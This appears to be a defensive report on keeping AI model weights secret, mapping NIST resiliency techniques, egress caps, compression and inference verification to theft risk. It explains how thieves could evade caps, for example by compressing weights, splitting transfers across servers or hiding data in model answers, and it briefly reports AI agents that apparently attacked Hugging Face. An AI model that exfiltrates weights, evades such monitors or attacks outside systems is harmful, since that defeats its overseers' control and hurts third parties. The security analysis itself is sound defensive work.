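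The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings*, a separate mapping of decoys to ATT&CK, lists decoys as protection against attackers who exploit software flaws to gain higher privileges, take over remote services or evade defences. Intruders typically do these things before copying anything out, so one who gets stuck on a decoy at that stage may never reach the weights. A decoy can therefore prevent a theft without interfering with the transfer itself.

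### Before and after the copy is complete

Not all the effects work at every stage of a theft, so how far the reply succeeds depends on the stage. Until the last part of the weights has left, all five can help. The laboratory can send the intruder to a decoy, block the route out, slow the transfer, cut it off or notice it. During this period, the framework does deal with confidentiality, and an engineer who ignored theft would be neglecting the Constrain objective.

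Once a thief has a complete and usable copy, Preclude, Impede and Limit can do little about that copy, though they still help to protect the next model. Ross, for example, suggests regularly replacing virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware) with fresh ones made from a clean master copy. This removes any malware planted on them, but it doesn't recover files the malware has already sent elsewhere.

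Encryption is a partial exception because it can preclude the harm without preventing the copying. If a thief copies an encrypted file and never gets the key, the contents stay secret. But the laboratory must have encrypted the file before the theft, and the servers that answer customers need the weights in a form they can compute with. A thief who reads the weights from those servers, or who also steals the key, has a usable copy.

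Expose can still work after the theft. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 had a requirement to confuse and mislead adversaries, and tainting was one way to meet it. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.3e* describes tainting as planting data whose later appearance proves that somebody exfiltrated it and may show where the thief is. A laboratory could try something similar by training its model to give a peculiar answer to a question that nobody would ordinarily ask. If another company's model gave the same answer, the laboratory would have evidence of a theft.

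That could help the laboratory warn the government, go to court or look for the weakness the thief used. But the method works only if someone outside the thief's organisation can query the stolen model. If a state ran the copy only on its own closed network, the laboratory could not test it. Even successful detection does not remove the thief's copy.

Redirect can also continue after the theft, by deceiving the thief about the copy's value. Ross and Pillitteri list deception about the value and authenticity of information among the main elements of their approach, and The Art of Service describes disinformation that devalues what the adversary believes it has stolen. Such deception could work well for an engineering drawing. A thief who finds two versions with different measurements may have to build the part to learn which is correct, and may come to distrust every other drawing from the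 same source.

Weights are easier to check. The thief can load the file, ask the model a few hundred questions and compare its answers with those from the laboratory's public service. This would quickly expose a file of random numbers or disprove a rumour that the real weights were faulty. The laboratory could prepare a more convincing decoy that answers ordinary questions well and fails only on rare and difficult ones. But a decoy that good would work for most purposes, so the laboratory would be giving the thief a useful model.

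## Which of the fourteen resiliency techniques help keep weights secret

An engineer using NIST's framework to protect weights has to choose among its fourteen techniques, because no organisation can use every technique and approach at once. Ross and colleagues describe what each technique is for, give examples, and list which techniques support or hinder one another. They do not rate the techniques by how well each protects secrecy.

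The effects in the table are therefore inferences from NIST's definitions and examples. A technique helps if it makes an unauthorised person less likely to get a complete and usable copy of the weights. Seven techniques help, the effect of six others depends on how engineers use them, and Redundancy can do harm.

| Technique | What it does to weights | Effect on secrecy (inferred) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
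| Segmentation | Separates the machines that hold weights from the rest of the network | Helps | The gateways between segments are few and well guarded |
| Privilege Restriction | Limits who can read the weights and what one person can do alone | Helps | No single person can lift the limits |
| Realignment | Takes unrelated functions and software off the machines that hold weights | Helps | The work does not move to an outside company that then needs the weights |
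| Analytic Monitoring | Looks for signs that somebody is reading or moving the weights | Helps | Somebody acts on the alarm in time |
| Contextual Awareness | Keeps a current list of every copy and of who can reach it | Helps | The list includes temporary and forgotten copies |
| Coordinated Protection | Makes a thief defeat several defences that work together | Helps | The defences do not share one weak point |
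| Adaptive Response | Cuts off accounts, machines or connections during an attack | Helps | Staff notice the attack, and the company accepts an interruption of service |
| Non-Persistence | Removes copies, services or connections when nobody needs them | Depends | Deleting idle copies helps; restarting a server that reloads the weights does not |
| Dynamic Positioning | Moves the weights, or splits them up | Depends | Each move creates another copy until staff erase the old one |
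| Deception | Encrypts or hides the real weights and sets out decoys | Depends | The key stays out of reach, or the intruder cannot recognise the decoys |
| Diversity | Uses different products for the same job | Depends | It helps if a thief must defeat all of them, and harms if any one will do |
| Unpredictability | Varies the timing or details of other defences | Depends | The defence that it accompanies already protects secrecy |
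| Substantiated Integrity | Checks that software and hardware are unaltered | Depends | The checks cover the systems that guard the weights |
| Redundancy | Adds copies of the weights | Can harm | Encrypted offline backups add little risk; running copies add much more |

### Techniques that make a theft harder

Segmentation means separating the parts of a system by how critical and trustworthy they are. Many companies already do this at the edge of their networks. Ross and colleagues want engineers to do it throughout the system, so that an intruder who gets past the edge meets further barriers.

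The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has produced a detailed design for protecting weights. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a standard of protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. The group envisions operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines isolated within a network that has no connection to any outside network. Training and running a model happen inside an enclave because they need direct access to the weights. Experiments that AI models write and carry out run elsewhere on the network, so an intruder who hijacks one still has to cross the enclave's boundary to reach the weights.

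A segment's boundary offers little protection against somebody already inside it. Segmentation makes an intruder less likely to reach the weights, but one who does will find the whole file, because each group of servers holds a complete copy.

Privilege Restriction deals with people and programs that have legitimate access. Ross and colleagues suggest limiting each account's rights, tying accounts to particular locations, and requiring two people to approve critical actions. Thiergart and colleagues apply the two-person rule to weights, and at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They propose enforcing the rule technically, for example by giving each person only part of the secret that unlocks the operation. They reason that private companies cannot vet employees as governments can, so a laboratory should expect that one trusted person may be working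 for somebody else.

Realignment means fitting systems more closely to their purpose, which includes removing functions that a machine does not need. An intruder might exploit any extra program on a server that holds weights, so a laboratory could move its billing, analytics and software testing to other servers.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and block all software in an enclave except programs that staff have tested and signed. They also ban interactive coding environments there, since these let a user write new code and run it at once. This is somewhat less convenient for researchers, and Ross and colleagues accept that locking systems down makes an organisation less agile.

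As a form of Realignment, Ross and colleagues suggest offloading nonessential functions to an outside provider that can perform them more securely. This works for payroll, but if the laboratory has a provider run the model itself, the provider needs the weights, which gives a thief a second organisation to attack.

Analytic Monitoring means looking for signs of an attack. Ross and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf monitoring tools are generally not good enough to detect advanced adversaries, and they recommend combining information from different sources. For example, a laboratory could compare its computer logs with its door records. If an administrator's account is used to read weights from a terminal in the data centre an hour after the administrator left the building, somebody else is probably using the account.

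They also suggest watching public sources for signs of a leak. This would reveal a theft if the thief posted the weights online, but not if a state stole them and kept them to itself.

Contextual Awareness means knowing what the organisation has and what condition it is in. Ross and colleagues give a real-time map of the network as an example, and the equivalent for weights would be an inventory of copies. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells of ways to steal weights, includes extra copies that become vulnerable because nobody monitors them properly. An engineer might copy a model to a test server and forget to delete it. Protections on the main servers don't cover that copy, and the laboratory cannot protect it until somebody knows it is there. The inventory also needs protection, because it would be very useful to a thief.

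Coordinated Protection makes separate defences work together. For example, if two people must approve every export of weights from storage, but the nightly backup program can read everything without approval, an intruder who takes over that program avoids the two-person rule. Ross and colleagues recommend analysing protections for gaps like this one and testing them with "red teams", specialists who play the attacker. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt against exfiltration also includes regular attempts to get data out.

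Adaptive Response covers what defenders do during an attack, such as disabling an account or isolating a machine. It depends on Analytic Monitoring or Contextual Awareness, because staff or an automatic system must detect an attack before they can respond. Whether they can respond before the copy is complete depends on how fast the transfer is and how quickly they act.

NIST again emphasizes continuity in Adaptive Response. Ross and colleagues define one approach as changing a system "without interrupting service", and another as reallocating resources without terminating critical functions. During a theft of weights, however, interrupting service may well be the best response. The technique allows for this, since their examples include emergency shutoffs and the automatic disabling of a system. But a laboratory would need to decide beforehand that staff may cut off service to paying customers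 in response to an alarm that could be false.

### Techniques that depend on how engineers use them

Non-Persistence means keeping information, services and connections only for as long as somebody needs them. Deleting idle copies of the weights helps secrecy directly. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 groups of servers during the day, each with its own copy of the weights, and needs only 8 of them for 12 hours at night. If it erased the other 12 copies every evening, it would hold an average of 14 copies instead of 20, or 30% fewer.

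The erasure has to be thorough. Ross and colleagues use the word "expunge" for removing something so that no data remains on a shared machine, whereas ordinary deletion often leaves the data on the disk until something else overwrites it. The twelve groups also have to reload the weights each morning, and a thief's transfer might be harder to notice among a dozen large transfers a day.

Restarting a server is another use of the same technique. It removes malware and may interrupt a slow theft, but the server loads the same weights when it restarts, so the number of copies stays the same. If the intruder can get back in by the original route, the restart only delays the theft briefly. Closing connections when nobody needs them is more useful, because a thief cannot send a file over a closed connection.

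Dynamic Positioning is meant to make important assets hard to find by distributing them or moving them around. But a computer moves a file to another machine by copying it and then deleting the original. Both machines hold the weights until the deletion, and an attacker could intercept them in transit. Moving weights also does little to hide them from an intruder with an administrator's account, who can look up the new location.

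The framework's advice on location conflicts with keeping weights secret. Ross and colleagues justify NIST's design principle "Make resources location-versatile" by pointing out that a database in a single data centre can become a single point of failure, and therefore a high-value target. Thiergart and colleagues, however, require each Weight Enclave to stay within one facility. A laboratory may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

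When a laboratory has to move more data out of an enclave than the outbound traffic limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted physical media. This is still Dynamic Positioning, since NIST's examples include moving storage media securely between facilities. It avoids exposing the data to a network, but it leaves an extra copy unless staff erase the original.

Two other forms of the technique carry less risk. Moving the sensors that detect intruders creates no new copies of the weights. Fragmentation, which splits information across components, could reduce what an attacker learns from each machine, but it works for weights only if the machines can still use the pieces.

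Ross and colleagues note that "Deception and Denial" would be a more accurate name for the Deception technique, because it includes hiding true information as well as spreading false information. They class encryption under it, both for stored data and for data in transit, along with "encrypted processing". Deception therefore includes some of the best protection for secrets.

Encryption protects stored weights, but a server has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues want to decrypt them only inside the accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. The chip would block the rest of the computer from its memory, decrypt the weights, do the calculations, and re-encrypt anything confidential before restoring access. An intruder who controlled the computer would see only encrypted data.

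Existing chips do not fully achieve this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. Current designs also lack a defence against an intruder who extracts data by combining operations that are each permitted. Hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories would have to press chip makers for them early.

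Decoy files, another form of Deception, work best where the weights are stored. Suppose an intruder finds ten files that look alike, one of them real, and has time to copy only one. A random choice gives a 10% chance of getting the weights. If the intruder has time to copy all ten, the decoys don't prevent the theft, though they may set off an alarm. On a machine answering customers, the intruder can see which file the serving software has loaded.

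Decoy credentials may be more worthwhile than a decoy weight file. Ross and colleagues mention "canary" credentials, such as a password that no employee uses. An intruder usually collects passwords before reaching the weights, so an attempt to log in with a false one can warn defenders earlier than a decoy file would. Decoy credentials also don't require a convincing imitation of a model. Tainting, or marking the real data, is also a form of Deception, but it helps only after a theft.

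Diversity can protect secrecy or weaken it, depending on how the different products are connected. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between facilities, so an eavesdropper has to defeat them all. If two devices each have a 1% chance of being defeated in a given year, and those chances are independent, the chance that both are defeated is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

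Suppose the laboratory uses two operating systems on its servers, so that a single flaw cannot stop the whole service. Each server holds a full copy of the weights, so a thief needs to break into only one of the two systems. With the same 1% for each system, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The service is more robust, but the weights are about twice as exposed as they would be with one operating system. Ross and colleagues warn of an adversary looking through alternative components for the path of least resistance.

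The benefit of using two suppliers also depends on how different their products are. Ross and colleagues caution that diversity can be "more apparent than real", because products with different names may contain the same software library. If a flaw in a shared library compromises both encryption devices, the second device adds little. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether several encryption devices in series can protect long-distance connections from a state.

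Ross and colleagues describe unpredictability as a technique that engineers always combine with another. If a laboratory checks its servers every day at noon, an intruder can plan to finish and leave before then. Checks at random times make such planning harder. Making users log in again at random intervals limits how long an intruder can use a hijacked session.

Rotating staff between roles, another of NIST's examples, makes it harder for two employees to sustain a conspiracy, but over a year it can put more people in a position to reach the weights. A laboratory could keep that number down by rotating duties within a small group.

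Substantiated Integrity means checking whether an adversary has altered something. These checks are more useful on the systems that guard the weights than on the weights themselves. An intruder may need to change the list of authorised users, disable the logging software, or replace a device's firmware before copying anything, and a good check can reveal the change. Checking the weights would not reveal a theft, because copying does not alter the file.

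Thiergart and colleagues make passing a software integrity check a condition for receiving the weights. When an accelerator starts up, it records measurements of the software it is running and signs them with a key built into the hardware. The sender verifies the signature and the measurements before transmitting any sensitive data, so a machine with altered firmware receives none. The method does not protect against someone who uses stolen but valid credentials on an unaltered machine.

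### Redundancy and the number of copies

Redundancy means providing several protected instances of something important. An engineer can calculate how much the extra copies of the weights add to the risk of theft. If p is the chance that a thief steals the copy at a given site within a year, and the n sites are independent, then:

chance that at least one copy is stolen = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a chance of 1% per site. For comparison, it also gives each site a separate 1% chance that an accident or attack destroys its copy, which makes the chance of losing all n copies 0.01ⁿ.

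| Sites | At least one copy stolen | Every copy destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

The second site brings most of the practical benefit. Beyond five, adding sites makes almost no difference to the risk of losing the model but keeps raising the risk of theft. The risk of theft also accumulates over time, reaching about 3% over three years for one site, 14% for five and 45% for twenty.

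These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the true yearly risk at an AI company's data centres. The assumption of independence also exaggerates both how much extra copies raise the risk of theft and how much they protect against destruction, because sites usually share administrators, software and suppliers. In the extreme case, where a single flaw opens all the sites or none, the chance of theft stays at 1% however many sites there are. If a single cause likewise destroyed all the copies or none, the chance of total loss would also stay at 1%. Real systems fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

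Uneven security across sites can raise the risk of theft. If four sites each have a 1% risk and a fifth, built more hastily, has a 5% risk, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 8.7%, compared with 4.9% if all five had a 1% risk. An attacker who can compare the sites will try the weakest.

A laboratory could offset the risk from extra copies by protecting each one better. To keep the total risk at 1% a year, it would have to reduce the risk at each site to about 0.2% with five sites, or about 0.05% with twenty. This is difficult on a fixed security budget, which would have to pay for more guards, inspections and monitoring. However, a single site may attract all of an attacker's attention, so its risk may be higher than 1%.

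Ross and colleagues write that Redundancy and Diversity together are effective at resisting attacks, but that using both will increase a system's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can try to get in, cause damage or take data out. They also warn that an adversary may target backup servers. They are mainly concerned about malware on a poorly protected backup, whereas for weights the danger is that the backup contains the secret.

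A backup kept for Redundancy does not have to be readable or connected to anything. NIST's definition of the Protected Backup and Restore approach includes protecting the backup's confidentiality. A laboratory could encrypt a copy of the weights, lock the drive in a vault, and keep the key somewhere else. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting the drive and an independent 1% chance of getting the key, the chance of getting both is 0.01%. Adding this backup to a single running site would raise the yearly risk of theft from 1% to about 1.01%, while adding a second running site would raise it to 1.99%.

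The reply is convincing for backups, provided the laboratory takes some precautions. It needs a spare copy of the key, because losing the 32-byte key would make the backup worthless. It also has to decrypt the backup to use it, and Ross and colleagues point out that systems are often exposed while they are being restored. They suggest closer monitoring during restoration.

However, an encrypted backup drive in a vault cannot serve customers the way a running copy does. The harm from Redundancy therefore comes mostly from the approach NIST calls Replication, which keeps synchronised duplicates in several places. Redundancy's third approach, Surplus Capacity, is harmless as long as the spare machines don't hold the weights. The laboratory can load the weights onto them after a failure, if it can accept the delay.

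### Where the techniques conflict

Techniques that protect secrecy can interfere with one another. Ross and colleagues warn that Segmentation can make Analytic Monitoring harder, because monitoring tools may not be able to see into a separate segment. Security staff outside a Weight Enclave need reports about what is happening inside, but a thief may try to hide data in this permitted outbound traffic. To limit this risk, the laboratory could analyse most of the records inside the enclave and send out only short alerts.

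Non-Persistence also complicates monitoring. Wiping a server each night may remove traces of how an intruder got in or what they copied. Moving audit records to offline storage, as NIST's list of examples suggests, would solve part of this problem. A laboratory that did this before each wipe could erase the weights without losing the evidence in those records.

Unpredictability makes unusual behaviour harder to recognise, because defenders who vary their routines have a less regular pattern to compare it with. Deception requires staff to know which files and accounts are false, and somebody has to keep the decoys up to date. The more people know which are false, the more likely an intruder posing as an employee is to find out.

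Ross and colleagues also list a possible conflict between Realignment and Redundancy. Realignment favours removing whatever a system does not need. For secrecy, that includes surplus copies of the model weights, but someone responsible for keeping the service running would want those copies as backups. NIST leaves such trade-offs to each organisation's risk management strategy, so a laboratory following the framework may put secrecy first but does not have to.

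### Advice to AI developers since 2024

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND recommended that developers centralise their copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, and reduce the number of people authorised to use them. RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and warned that adequate security might require much more investment than companies were on course to make.

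The same arithmetic supports both recommendations. Suppose each employee with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of an account to someone who steals them. With fifty such employees, the chance of at least one theft is 4.9% per year, and with ten it is 1.0%. In NIST's terms, RAND's advice amounts to Privilege Restriction, Analytic Monitoring and as little Replication as possible. The advice comes from a study of how to keep weights secret, and it supports the conclusion that additional copies are a liability.

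RAND's 2024 report also defined five security levels, the highest of which is SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a US national effort to reach SL5.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to the research ideas that make a model work well. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, limiting where complete ideas exist and who can reach them, which corresponds to Segmentation and Privilege Restriction. RAND describes 44 ways to attack these ideas and concludes that they are harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed.

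The comparison shows how much the table's verdicts depend on the secret being one enormous file. An employee can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Deleting idle copies from servers and limiting how much data can leave a building do little to prevent that. Stricter protection also has different drawbacks, since RAND expects substantial restrictions on ordinary research at the higher levels.

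The SL5 draft is considerably stricter about protecting weights than RAND's basic advice. Besides isolating the enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues would keep all the protected network's equipment in specially built rooms with no wireless devices, and would require two authorised people to be present whenever staff enter unescorted. Their architecture relies most on Segmentation, Privilege Restriction and Realignment, but also uses Diversity in the encryption devices and integrity checks on the chips.

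The draft names availability as an objective alongside confidentiality and integrity, but says little about keeping extra copies of the weights to achieve it. That is weak evidence against Redundancy, because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. A later version could include rules on backups.

The draft is also intended mainly for a laboratory whose models are close to automating AI research, when their value comes increasingly from work inside the company, rather than for protecting every model that a company sells. The public cannot reach any part of the protected network. A company could keep its newest model in one or two enclaves for its own research and serve an older model from ordinary data centres, but the older weights would then be exposed to the risks of replication.

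Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among other contributors, but state that the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement of everything in the draft. It also does not mean that either company has built such a system. The Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

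If each enclave is confined to one facility and large transfers have to go on physical media, companies might be unable to train a model across several data centres, because the machines have to exchange large amounts of data as they adjust the weights. Laboratories that want to train this way may find the restrictions hard to accept. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could continue if couriers carried the updates between sites once a day, and they ask for better ideas.

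## Whether a theft can be detected and stopped before the copy is complete

A laboratory that notices an intruder copying its weights can keep most of the file secret if staff cut the connection in time. It has a better chance of stopping the theft than the victims of most data thefts because the file is so large. An intruder can send a stolen password in a fraction of a second, but sending a terabyte of weights may take hours or months, depending on how fast data can leave the building.

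### Time-based security

The security writer Winn Schwartau set out a way to analyse this race in *Time-based security explained* (1998). A defence holds if:

P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the defences delay the attacker. D is the time the defenders take to detect the attack, and R is the time they take to react and stop it.

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop with an ordinary glass window. Robbers can break the glass at once, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers assume the police will need two minutes to arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner can work out how much the robbers could take in that time.

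For computer networks, Schwartau also sets P to zero, because nobody knows how long a firewall or password system will withstand a new attack. He imagines an alarm after ten seconds, two minutes to notify somebody, five minutes for that person to reach a place where they can act, and two minutes to fix the problem, which gives an exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. But he warns that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, from five o'clock on Friday to nine o'clock on Monday.

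He adds that confidentiality, integrity and availability need separate measurements, because breaches of each take different lengths of time. For the confidentiality of weights, engineers can calculate one part of P, the time needed to transfer the file. P is at least that long, even if an intruder gets past every access control instantly.

Building designers make similar calculations. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* recommends that the barriers around an asset delay an intruder for as long as the guards need to respond, counting only the delay after the intruder is first detected. A slow transfer likewise helps a laboratory only if somebody notices it early enough. If the alarm goes off on day 92 of a 93-day transfer, staff have one day left to react.

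### How long the transfer takes

The transfer time is:

T = 8S / (rB)

S is the size of the file in bytes, and multiplying by 8 converts it to bits. B is the outbound rate in bits per second. r is the compression factor, or how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. For one terabyte at 1 gigabit per second, without compression, T is 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours.

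| Outbound rate | One terabyte, uncompressed | The same file, 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

The factor of 16 is illustrative, because it is uncertain how much a thief could compress a large model. The times are calculated for a thief who uses the whole connection. A thief trying to avoid notice would use less of it and take longer.

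With Schwartau's exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds, an intruder sending data at 1 gigabit per second could send about 69 gigabytes before being stopped. That is 7% of the uncompressed file, but more than the entire compressed file, which is 62.5 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, the intruder could send about 0.1% of the compressed file in the same time, but 46% of it over an unattended 64-hour weekend.

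### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) has the newest figures on dwell time. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, drew them from the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for cyber espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Attacks involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in, had an average dwell time of 393 days.

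The median espionage case therefore went unnoticed for longer than it would take to send a terabyte at 1 megabit per second. Even the median for all cases, 14 days, is more than twice the 5.8 days needed to send the compressed file.

Dwell time is only a rough substitute for D, though. It starts at the break-in, and an intruder may need weeks to find the weights and get the rights to read them, so staff might discover a 122-day intrusion only a few days into the transfer. A large transfer is also easier to notice than an intruder who is trying to stay hidden. But dwell time leaves out the time needed to react, which has to fit into the same period.

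Detection time also depends on how an organisation learns of an attack. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, organisations that detected an intrusion themselves took about nine days, compared with a median of 25 days when an outsider told them. Mandiant found that the attackers notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Criminals who want a ransom have to make contact, which shortens the overall median, but a state that has copied a model's weights has no reason to make contact.

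Mandiant's sample contains only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, so it cannot show how long the best state attackers stay hidden. The true median for such attackers could be much longer than 122 days. An AI laboratory with unusually good monitoring might detect an intrusion much sooner than the average victim, but Mandiant gives no separate figure for AI laboratories.

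Recorded break-in dates may also be too late if the oldest evidence is gone. In Mandiant's announcement of *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show how an intruder got in nearly 400 days earlier. Some attackers also erase logs. A laboratory without this evidence might not even know whether the thief had taken a tenth of the weights or all of them.

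Laboratories can also be slow to notice what their own systems are sending out. OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its AI agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face a week earlier, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI's finding.

### Egress caps

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It makes T longer, and it can also make D shorter, because a thief who tries to copy faster will hit the limit and may set off an alarm.

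In May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic introduced caps on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the caps as preliminary and experimental. To put them in place, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

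Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems. This approach applies the assume-breach rule to secrecy. The company also considers the limits a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thinks may eventually be necessary.

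But the 2025 measures were part of the ASL-3 standard, which was not designed to stop states that specifically target the company, other APT-level attackers, or sophisticated insiders. The measures are therefore evidence that a laboratory has used caps, but not that caps can stop the attackers that resiliency engineers plan for.

Anthropic did not publish the transfer rate its caps allow with the 2025 measures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in April 2026, omits some details, partly to avoid revealing current protections to attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to transfer Anthropic's models.

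Besides capping how much data can leave, an organisation can use "default-deny egress", which lets machines send data only to approved destinations. The essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports an analysis of 70 breaches, which concluded that more than 65% could have been prevented or seriously hindered by three controls: default-deny egress, hardware-backed logins and strict control over which programs can run. This is one analyst's judgement about the three controls together, so it does not show how much default-deny egress would achieve alone. A company that sells access to a model must also approve its customers as destinations, so the rule does not stop data from going to a thief who is a customer.

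### Why the cap cannot be very low

A cap on how fast machines that serve customers can send out data must be high enough to let their answers through. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a customer who receives ten pages of text a day receives about 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. If 100 million people use the service each day, the company sends out 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example above. This averages 278 megabits per second, and the cap must be higher to handle busy hours.

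Pictures, speech and video require far more data. By the same estimates, one picture a day multiplies the data per customer by about 50. Adding half an hour of speech and half an hour of video multiplies it by more than 38,000. A company could not set its cap below this traffic without turning customers away.

Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce pictures or video. The cap on outgoing data from the language model's machines would then only have to allow for text. They also mention Greenblatt's 2024 proposal to compress the answers before they leave, which would let the company lower the cap further. A research enclave that serves no customers has less to send out and can have a much lower cap.

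The cap must also apply to all the machines together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own cap of 1 megabit per second, the whole terabyte could leave in 13 minutes instead of 93 days.

### How far compression shortens the transfer

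Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they stop before the compressed model becomes too slow or inaccurate for customers. Brown and colleagues reasoned that a thief can compress a model much further, because the thief can repair it afterwards with some additional training.

They tested this on Qwen2, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller of the two models they used has 1.5 billion weights and scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. After they compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight and repaired it, it scored 54.9%. The repair needed only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. They also gave the same repair training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6%, about as well as guessing. Most of the repaired model's ability therefore came from the compressed weights rather than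 the repair.

The larger model, with 7 billion weights, lost more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. But Brown and colleagues repaired it with a twentieth as much text, so the result does not show that larger models are harder to compress.

They suspect the opposite. They suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, could become 160 times smaller. But for that model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not what the model could still do. The best evidence for their claim of 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs" is therefore at the lower end of that range, and it comes from one small model and one test of knowledge. A compressed model might keep its knowledge but do worse at long or difficult tasks.

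The compression factor also depends on how many bits per weight the model starts with. Brown and colleagues describe 1.15 bits per weight as sixteenfold compression, although it is closer to fourteenfold for a model stored at 16 bits per weight. The one-terabyte model with one trillion weights already uses only 8 bits per weight. Compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it about seven times smaller, and the transfer at 1 megabit per second would take 13 days, rather than the 5.8 days implied by sixteenfold compression.

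For a model of 1.8 trillion weights, Brown and colleagues estimate that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days. They assume a factor of 32, which they call extreme, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. If p is the daily chance and T is the transfer time in days, then:

chance that the theft succeeds = (1 − p)ᵀ

The same formula can connect transfer times with Mandiant's dwell times. If the daily chance of detection is constant, a median dwell time of 14 days corresponds to a 4.8% chance of detection each day, and a median of 122 days to 0.57%. The table gives the chance of detecting the thief before a transfer at 1 megabit per second is complete.

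| Median time to detection | Chance of detection per day | Caught during 93 days | Caught during 5.8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all Mandiant cases) | 4.8% | 99% | 25% |
| 122 days (espionage) | 0.57% | 41% | 3% |
| 693 days (assumed by Brown and colleagues) | 0.1% | 9% | 0.6% |

A laboratory that detects intruders as quickly as the typical Mandiant victim would almost always notice the theft before an uncompressed transfer finished, but would usually be too late if the file were 16 times smaller. Against a typical espionage group, it would probably be too late in either case. The table also leaves out reaction time, which would further lower the chance of stopping the theft.

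However, the formula assumes that sending more data does not make a thief easier to detect. Brown and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it would not hold where an egress cap with an alarm works as intended. They also ignore the computing work of compressing the weights inside the laboratory's systems, which could reveal the thief too.

Training a model to make its weights harder to compress increased their compressed size by only 3–10%, which would lengthen a 5.8-day transfer to 6.4 days at most. The researchers who tested this think the most promising defence is a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was taken, but the mark does not stop the transfer.

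### Checking the answers that leave the building

A thief who controls a server could hide stolen data in its answers to customers, which the cap has to let through. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a way to reduce how much of this traffic a thief can use.

A language model chooses each token (a fragment of text) partly at random. The computer derives the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, question and seed can repeat the calculation. If the thief has altered the answer to carry hidden data, the two answers will differ.

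In the proposed system, a logging server records each question, answer and seed. A separate verification server repeats a random sample of the calculations, and security staff investigate significant differences from the recorded answers. Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it because the server can examine all the answer's tokens at once.

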